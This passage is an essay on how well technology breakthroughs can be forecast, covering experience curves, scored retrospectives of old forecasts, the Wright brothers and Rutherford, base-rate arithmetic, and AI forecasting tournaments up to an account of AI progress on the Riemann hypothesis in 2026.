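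### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters don't have to count the steps if someone has measured their combined effect. Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates a product's cost to the total number ever made:

cost = a × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, and a and b are constants for that product. Every doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if b is about 0.32. A generalised form of Moore's law uses time instead, so that the cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. (Gordon Moore's original prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip.)

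If production grows by a steady percentage a year, it doubles at regular intervals, so the two laws give the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) describes tests in which the two kinds of forecast nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law needs a forecast of production before it can give a date, so the yearly version is easier to use.

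Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the yearly version on past data. They began with cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five changes and projected it forward. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead to compare with actual costs.

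Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is K. A forecast can go wrong because of future shocks, and because the forecaster has misjudged the trend. Over τ years, the future shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ, and so the variance by τ². The total is

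K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the typical error, in multiples of K, for a technology with five past yearly changes and one with 33.

| Years ahead (τ) | m = 5 | m = 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast for next year but a lot to one for 20 years ahead. When a forecast covers more years than the record does (τ > m), as any long-range forecast about a young technology does, misjudging the trend contributes more to the error than all the future shocks together.

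In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond measure the squared error in units of the estimated K² and multiply the bracket by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.07 for 33 past changes and 2 for five. With three, the expected squared error is infinite.

The formula correctly described how errors grew with the forecast horizon, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks don't cancel as well as independent ones would. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the spread of errors matched the model well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, roughly as the formula implies. Trends sometimes break, but the breaks in these data weren't large or common enough to make the method useless.

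They used the method to forecast solar module prices from 33 years of yearly changes. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year after 2013, with a 5% chance that they would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Deutsch's rule against assigning probabilities to future knowledge would forbid this forecast, even though the method behind it has been tested.

These tests give the method an advantage that a real forecaster wouldn't have, because Farmer and Lafond needed the full records to leave out the 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Solar modules have since become about 2,300 times cheaper, while nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. In 1960 nobody had enough data to know which of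 the two would get cheaper. Expert opinion wasn't much help either, since for several decades experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

The technologies that improve fastest also improve most irregularly. On a logarithmic scale, transistor costs fell by about 0.50 a year, with a K (the measure of irregularity) of 0.24. DNA sequencing costs fell by 0.84 a year with a K of 0.83, while polystyrene costs fell by 0.06 with a K of 0.09. So a forecaster can't apply the error margin for an ordinary chemical to a field with exceptionally fast progress.

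All of this concerns the cost of things people can already buy. A price record can't begin until there is a product, and it doesn't show when the first working version of a different product will appear. Forecasters who use AI trends avoid this problem by extrapolating something they can already measure, such as METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. They then have to argue that some value on that scale corresponds to the ability in question.

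### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most long-range technology forecasts are lists of things somebody expects to exist, not extrapolations of a cost record. One of the best known is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each of the 100 on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

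About 45 of the 100 forecasts were accurate based on their average ratings, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The highest-rated forecasts included business use of computers and cheap, high-capacity communication. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

A hit rate of 45% isn't bad in itself, since some of the ideas were quite radical, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have been too confident. They wrote that one could find responsible opinion that each item was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. That is ambiguous, but they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that Muehlhauser converts to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list had more than an 83% chance. If they gave each item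 92%, their Brier score was about 0.47, and they would have done much better, at 0.25, by saying "50%" every time.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher hit rate. It covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

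*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a broader study, found a much lower success rate. Mullins and her colleagues extracted forecasts for at least ten years ahead from 16 documents and could check 435 of the forecasts. Of these, 35% succeeded, as did 37% of the technology forecasts.

Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Mullins counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date. For a 20-year forecast, that allowed an error of six years either way, so an event that came ten years early counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if the technology existed in any advanced country by the time of judging, whether as a tested system, a product for sale or even an experiment in military use. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is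 made" from the forecasts. When they asked only whether a forecast had pointed to a promising area where research had advanced and was still active, 89% qualified, which suggests that people can often forecast a technology's direction even when they can't forecast its timing.

Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject of the forecast. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communication and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found that about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts in the Kahn and Wiener list were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. As Kott and Perconti report, he suggested that "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" were already visible in computing in 1967. This fits with the evidence on cost trends, because when a technology has long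 been improving steadily, a forecaster mainly has to ask what becomes possible if the improvement continues. The success of computing forecasts is therefore less relevant to AI abilities that have no such history of improvement.

Mullins found that forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. The trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so the success rate may depend as much on the document as on the method.

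Her test doesn't support her further conclusion that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. The test checked whether any method was significantly worse than guessing. It didn't find one, but that isn't evidence that the methods were better, and expert opinion scored lower than the guess.

Mullins found that long-range forecasts succeeded about as often as short-range ones, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But her scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, so these figures don't show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. An earlier study of technology forecasts by some of the same researchers used a similar rule and found a success rate of 38–39% up to ten years ahead and 14% beyond. The two results are hard to reconcile, and it is still unclear how distance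 affects accuracy.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser then worked, had commissioned the Mullins study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) was disappointed by this whole literature. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's unclear whether a chess program would count. Few forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high hit rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also wasn't convinced by the estimate of how often a guess would be right.

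All of these hit rates also leave out technologies that appeared without anybody predicting them, and this gap matters more for judging Popper's argument. Kott and Perconti acknowledge it and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious an error as predicting one that never comes. They still conclude that the long-term future of technology is "not unknowable". That is fair for the technologies on their list, but a forecaster could be right about every item on a list and still miss the invention that mattered most. The studies don't measure how often that happens.

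### Whether AI advanced through a few ideas or many

AI developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these improvements made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A smooth trend like this looks like the sum of many small steps, and if it is, it should be fairly predictable.

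Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the improvement came from. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than half. The improvements also weren't independent. Multiplying their separate effects would give a gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but together they gave only 7.9 times. A forecaster who assumed they were independent would therefore expect too much.

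They then looked at what happens as models get larger. The Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is the basis of today's language models, succeeded the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. Within the range they tested, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the performance target became more demanding. The other changes they tested this way had nearly the same effect at every size.

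Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing of model size against the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer makes up 72% of the total and the two innovations together make up 88%.

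The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figure of 352 comes from extending a curve far beyond the experiments' range. Changing the estimated difference between the curves by 25% still left the two innovations with most of the gain. But the experiments didn't cover improvements in training data, which could explain part of the remaining gap with the estimate of 22,000. The analysis also stops at 2023, so it leaves out newer methods such as training models to reason at length. It is reasonable to think that a few ideas dominated this period, but it is much less clear that they produced 88% of the progress, or that the pattern has continued.

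If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, the smooth trend was misleading. One large idea became more valuable each year because developers kept using more computation, which grew about fourfold a year in notable models. The measured gain in efficiency could therefore rise steadily even in years when nobody discovered anything important. The gain also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of one modern type would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

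The trend is still useful for forecasting, but the forecast depends on what caused it. A trend that comes from many small discoveries should continue as long as researchers keep working at a similar pace. One that comes from a single idea and growing budgets could slow sharply if the budgets stop growing, unless researchers find another idea of the same kind. A forecaster can't tell which kind of trend it is from the past curve alone.

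Such an idea may also be hard to recognise when it arrives. An innovation whose advantage grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment, or even inferior to what it will replace, and researchers may have to spend a lot on computation to discover its advantage. A forecaster counting the insights that AI still needs could therefore list one as missing when somebody has already published it.

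## Confidence that a breakthrough will not come soon

People can believe that a breakthrough is far away when they are about to make it themselves. In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina. It flew as far as 389 feet, and the engineer Octave Chanute told them that nobody had ever done better. But the wings gave only about a third of the lift that the brothers had calculated, and they couldn't explain why. Wilbur concluded that people would not fly for a very long time. In December 1903, the brothers flew an aeroplane with an engine.

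It is unclear how long Wilbur Wright thought human flight would take. *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces a 1908 speech in Paris in which he recalled telling Orville that it would take 50 years. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a page about the 1901 glider, quotes a written account in which he remembered predicting that it would not happen "within our lifetime". He was 34 at the time, so the two predictions are roughly the same. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three recollections date from after the brothers had succeeded, when exaggerating their earlier pessimism would have made a better story.

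The obstacle turned out to be the brothers' quite ordinary reliance on other people's figures for lift. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. Wilbur was a few months from solving the problem that had made him think flight was at least a lifetime away.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Nine years later, physicists had a nuclear reactor running.

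*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, argues that the remark was reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing an experiment in which two of his colleagues had fired protons at lithium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains that each lithium nucleus that split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than came out. In the wording it gives, Rutherford was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and with those qualifications he was right.

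He seems to have said stronger things too. An editor's note in Leo Szilard's memoirs quotes Rutherford as believing that "we are not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. Decades later, in an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalled Rutherford spending at least 20 minutes of a talk insisting that it would never happen, because it is so hard to bring nuclei close together. Teller admitted that he couldn't repeat the words. If Teller remembered the reason correctly, it was a poor one by 1933, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Unlike protons, neutrons have no charge, so the positive charge of a nucleus doesn't repel them.

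*Advent calendar #23* summarises a different explanation from the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Rutherford did say publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would succeed until people had learned to live in peace. But Badash and colleagues also quote a letter to an old friend, apparently from around 1920, in which he wrote that he slept soundly because anything of the kind would have happened on Earth long ago if it were feasible. The letter predates the discovery of the neutron, so it doesn't refute Jenkin. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark isn't a case of excessive confidence. It seems more likely that Rutherford made a sound calculation about one method and sometimes added an "ever" that the calculation didn't support.

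Szilard read about the talk in the newspapers. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford couldn't know what someone else might invent. Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences* (1968) that he thought of a chain reaction while crossing a London street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation didn't apply to a chain reaction, because the neutrons don't have to be accelerated.

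But Szilard didn't know of an element that behaved this way. He first suspected beryllium, because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't interest other physicists. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus days earlier, which was the discovery his 1933 idea needed, but he didn't hear about it until January.

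Enrico Fermi, the physicist who would later build the first reactor, was also doubtful. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell how the physicist Isidor Rabi took Szilard's idea to Fermi in 1939. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and, when questioned, explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

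Fermi's 10% estimate is a much weaker example of excessive confidence than Wright's remark, because things to which a careful person gives 10% should happen one time in ten. Nobody had yet measured whether uranium releases spare neutrons when it splits. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium as part of a neutron source, and saw the neutrons with a colleague in a single afternoon that March. Fermi was already working on his own experiment, so his low estimate hadn't stopped him from checking. Even after the neutrons were seen, a chain reaction wasn't assured. The US government's account of the bomb project, which Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces in *Statement Of The Problem*, explains that some neutrons escape and that uranium and impurities absorb others without any nucleus splitting. If uranium had absorbed too many, there would presumably have been no chain reaction.

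### What a 50-year lower bound commits a forecaster to

Muehlhauser used Wright and Rutherford to introduce his complaint about computer scientists who called the future very hard to predict and then put a technology more than 50 years away. A little arithmetic shows how strong a claim that is. Suppose that the breakthrough has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 50 years is

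(1 − h)⁵⁰

For this to be 95%, h has to be about 0.1%, and the average wait, which is 1/h, is then nearly 1,000 years.

| Confidence that it is over 50 years away | Chance each year | Average wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 73 years | 13% |
| 80% | 0.45% | 225 years | 4% |
| 95% | 0.10% | 975 years | 1% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 4,975 years | 0.2% |

People who say "more than 50 years" probably mean something like 60 to 150 years, and few mean a thousand. This belief is consistent only if the yearly chance stays close to zero for decades and rises later, and the forecaster needs a reason to expect that. One possible reason is that many steps remain. If a technology needs 25 independent steps that take 3.2 years each on average, the average wait is 80 years, and there is a 98% chance that it will take more than 50. But to make this argument, the forecaster must know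 how many steps remain and how long they take, which is a lot to know about the future.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a problem is moderately hard, with a 2% chance of being solved each year, or so hard that nobody will solve it this century. A moderately hard problem has about a 64% chance of being solved within 50 years. To be 95% sure that the solution is more than 50 years away, the forecaster must therefore think there is at most about an 8% chance that the problem is only moderately hard. But someone who is at least about 92% sure that a problem is extremely hard can't also claim to have no idea how hard it is.

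A pessimist could reply that past failure is evidence, and it is. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to count it. It treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely before anyone has tried. After n years of failure, the chance of m more years of failure is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Researchers have pursued human-level AI since about 1956. If we ignored everything else we know about AI, 70 years of failure would give an 88% chance of ten more, but only a 59% chance of 50 more. A 95% chance of 50 more would require about 950 years of past failure. So a person who knows very little about AI can reasonably say "probably not this decade", but can't confidently rule out human-level AI for the next 50 years.

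The rule is crude because it counts a year in which three people worked on a problem the same as a year in which 100,000 did, so it tends to be too pessimistic about growing fields. It would also have been little help in forecasting flight, which people had attempted for centuries before light petrol engines made it much easier.

### Why a missing solution looks like a distant one

In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser thinks Wright was "zoomed in" on the difficulties of flight, couldn't see a way past them, and took his own ignorance as information about the problem, going from "I don't see how to do this" to "this is very hard" to "this is a long way off". He doubts that Wright wanted flight to be far away. Muehlhauser also suspects a double standard. Scientists learn to doubt confident claims, so refusing to say that AI will come soon feels like good scientific caution. Saying that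 AI will *not* come soon feels the same, although it is just as much a claim.

A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that scientists are trying to appear serious. On this view, a scientist who predicts a breakthrough that doesn't come looks like a naive enthusiast, while one who wrongly predicts that nothing will happen loses little standing. "We know very little about the future" and "AI is fifty years off" both sound serious, so the same person will agree with both without noticing that they conflict. This seems plausible, but neither the reader nor Muehlhauser offers a test that could distinguish between the two explanations.

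Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, claims more broadly that people thought flight and atomic energy were fifty years away or impossible, both a century before they arrived and five years before. In 2017 he extended the argument to AI. He said that researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with today's tools, though they will have much better ones in a few years, and that most of them don't know what the leading group, which makes the breakthrough, knows. He described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers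 to. Language models reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

If Yudkowsky is right, the fact that a breakthrough looks far away is almost no evidence that it is. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to be near or far, and experts call it distant 95% of the time when it is far and 70% of the time when it is near. If they call it distant, our credence that it is far should rise only from 50% to 58% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)). If they call it distant equally often in both cases, our credence should stay at 50%. It doesn't follow that the breakthrough is near, as Yudkowsky himself points out, noting that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

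The historical cases support a milder version of his claim. By the end of 1902 the Wrights had a glider they could control and were planning an engine and propellers, so they had about a year's notice. Nuclear physicists had almost four years between the splitting of uranium and the first reactor, and several of them saw the possibility within weeks. In both cases people close to the work noticed when the central obstacle was overcome, but they couldn't tell in advance when that would happen, and most other people didn't hear about it.

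### Pessimists who were right

A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* objected that Yudkowsky had hand-picked these stories instead of looking at the overall pattern, and pointed out that the moon landing looked a few years off in 1964, as it was. Muehlhauser agreed that some advances are easier to predict and added a note saying so. His argument is about technologies that need an insight, whereas by 1964 the United States already had a moon programme, a budget and a list of things to build.

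Overly optimistic predictions are also easy to find. Badash and colleagues report that in 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light people's bicycles. Other writers expected radium to drive cars. Wilbur Wright did better with a later prediction, made after he had done the work himself and knew what it involved. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he still maintained that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Three of the Wrights' rivals in France had predicted that people there would surpass the brothers within three months, and two years had since passed.

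Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations is a fairer test, because nobody chose it to make pessimists look wrong. About 45 of the innovations had arrived by 2000, so someone who had been 95% sure that each one would take longer would have been wrong about 45 times instead of the expected five. But Kahn and Wiener picked innovations they thought very likely, and many needed only incremental work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people are wrong when they rule out a technology that depends on a missing insight.

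Flying cars and fusion power are common examples of technologies that disappointed optimists. Someone who said in 1960 that no fusion plant would be supplying electricity within 50 years was right. One reader of Muehlhauser's essay argued that people had misunderstood the problem of flying cars. Engineers have built small aircraft that can drive on roads, but not a transport system in which millions of ordinary people can fly safely. Such a system would also need automation and new rules, and a bad pilot can do more damage than a bad driver. A pessimist may therefore have much better grounds for doubting that a technology will be cheap and common by some date than for doubting that anyone will make it work once.

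The philosopher Nicholas Agar and the editor Stuart Whatley think the more serious bias is towards optimism. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, they describe "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever experts can imagine achieving with technology is almost within reach. We remember the moon landing and the end of smallpox, and forget the many times when technology failed to solve a problem. Ignorance makes the bias worse, because someone who doesn't know the later steps towards a cure for cancer can't see what might go wrong with them, so the whole path looks easy. Agar and Whatley say the bias matters most in experts who can propose technological solutions, especially if they have something to sell.

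In Agar and Whatley's essay, experts who can't see the remaining steps conclude that the goal is near, whereas in Muehlhauser's explanation they conclude that it is distant. Both mistakes probably happen, and which one a person makes may depend on whether they are promoting their own goal or being asked about somebody else's. The remedy for both is to give a wider range of dates. Horizon bias is a reason to distrust a promise of a cure within ten years, but not to be 95% sure that there won't be one within 50.

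Agar and Whatley accept that a lone genius could solve one of these problems tomorrow. They compare relying on this to bidding for a mansion because you have bought a lottery ticket, which is foolish even if you win. That is good advice about spending money, but it doesn't help us estimate when a breakthrough will come. We know the odds of a lottery because we know how many tickets there are, and we have no similar basis for calculating the odds of a cure for cancer. The bid is also a mistake even if the buyer is less than 95% sure of losing, so a breakthrough can be unwise to rely on without being very unlikely.

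None of this shows that Muehlhauser's scientists were overconfident in the psychologists' sense. He withdrew that charge because he didn't have their other forecasts. A scientist who had ruled out 20 technologies with 95% confidence, and had been wrong about one, would be perfectly calibrated. That record would also show that the scientist knew something about the future, so they should not claim otherwise.

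### When a firm lower bound is justified

Another reader asked Muehlhauser when people can be confidently pessimistic. The clearest case is an impossibility proof, such as the one for squaring the circle. The reader also mentioned perpetual motion machines, which would break laws of physics tested about as thoroughly as anything in science. Such an argument can justify pessimism over any period, but only about exactly what it rules out. The proof about the circle covers only constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and people can square the circle with other tools.

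A calculation of physical requirements can also justify confidence that a breakthrough will not come soon. The reader's example was travel at close to the speed of light. Accelerating one tonne to 90% of that speed takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules even with a perfect engine, which is roughly a fifth of the energy the world uses in a year. A spacecraft for people would weigh far more, and no practical engine comes close to the necessary performance. It is therefore reasonable to be very confident that nobody will make such a journey within 50 years. But the calculation has to cover every method that might work. Rutherford's was correct for proton beams but did not apply to neutrons.

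A problem may be solved soon even if much easier related problems look far off. A mathematically minded reader suggested that such a problem is probably far off too. He gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians couldn't even prove the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker statement that follows from it. But any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also prove the Lindelöf hypothesis, so the easier problem doesn't have to be solved first.

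A firm bound can also come from a long construction time with known steps. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. If someone proposed another machine of that size today, we could be very confident that it wouldn't be running in five years. Muehlhauser similarly suggests that he would trust a negative forecast more if it came from a model with many parts that the forecaster had checked against data. Such bounds often hold for five or ten years but seldom for 50, because over a longer period someone may find a way to avoid the slow steps. They also suit forecasts of widespread use better than forecasts of a first success. A roboticist who knows how long it takes to build factories, test products for safety and bring down costs can be confident that few homes will have a dexterous robot in three years, but can't use that knowledge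 to predict whether somebody will invent a good robot hand next year.

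## How forecasts of AI breakthroughs have fared

Few of the old technology forecasts came with probabilities, so they are hard to score. Since 2022, hundreds of people have made numerical forecasts about AI with fixed deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to show where the forecasts went wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

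The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
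| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad this is depends on how closely the four results are linked. Suppose each figure is the chance of at least that much progress. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If all four depended on a single thing, such as the overall pace of progress in language models, they would all happen whenever the least likely one did. The chance would then be 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because similar models produced all four results. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic in that case, but the experts could have been unlucky.

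Both groups, which had underestimated progress in AI, overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may partly come from a general expectation that technology moves fast, as well as from knowing about AI.

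Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

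Deutsch claims that nobody can know the probability of an outcome that depends on new knowledge. The participants clearly weren't guessing, but their overall scores are only weak evidence against him. As the institute points out, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Doing well on those questions doesn't require foreseeing any discovery. The four AI questions come closer to testing his claim, and the forecasters did badly on them.

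### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made their own forecasts about the Olympiad in late 2021, while arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave less than 8%.

They staked credit instead of money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" if an AI won gold. That is the right amount, because Yudkowsky had given the result about twice the probability that Christiano had, and a factor of two is one bit of information. A reader who had thought the two men's views of AI progress equally plausible should have moved to about 67% in favour of Yudkowsky's when the gold came in July 2025. That is a modest shift, and "at least 16%" was not a prediction that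 an AI would win gold. But it was a better forecast than either group made in the tournament.

The systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several AI systems had perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The Riemann hypothesis

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, as an example of a problem that needs a new insight, and nobody can predict when such an insight will come.

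The hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number of primes up to n is close to what it would be if every whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and the difference never grows much faster than √n. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,630 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below √n, which is 1,000. In Riemann's own version, a certain function equals zero only at points on one line, the critical line, apart from some zeros that don't matter here.

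In 2020, the user isinlor posted the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. In late 2025, a forecast shown beside the question had 21 forecasters expecting an answer in December 2059. In July 2026, forecasts on a separate Metaculus question pointed to the 2040s, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz shows in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

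These dates were much earlier than the base rate implied. Laplace's rule, applied to 167 years of failure, gives a 0.6% chance of success in the next year and a 5% chance within nine years, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2194. The forecasters had clearly taken AI into account, but they gave it too little weight.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude soon gave up and turned to the related problem of proving that a minimum share of the relevant zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that even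 on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway" from these approaches to a proof.

Maynard's remark, like the careful version of Rutherford's, was about the approaches he knew of, and nothing since has shown he was wrong about them. But a reader could easily have taken "these methods won't do it" to mean "nobody will do it soon", which is a different claim.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved an important open problem. One showed that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. Aaronson thought this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that around this time Terence Tao, one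 of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 as the date for a proof.

Tao did not dismiss AI in *Math 2.0* (2026), his slides for an October talk. He wrote that anyone with enough computing power could now solve many problems that people had thought difficult, but that most problems at the frontier of mathematics "remain unsolved, even with massive computational expenditure". That was true, and the Riemann hypothesis looked like an obvious example.

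In mid-November, the Metaculus estimate was 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though not close to 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for a forecast. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The next morning he read that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the hypothesis with Claude.

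### How the proof came about

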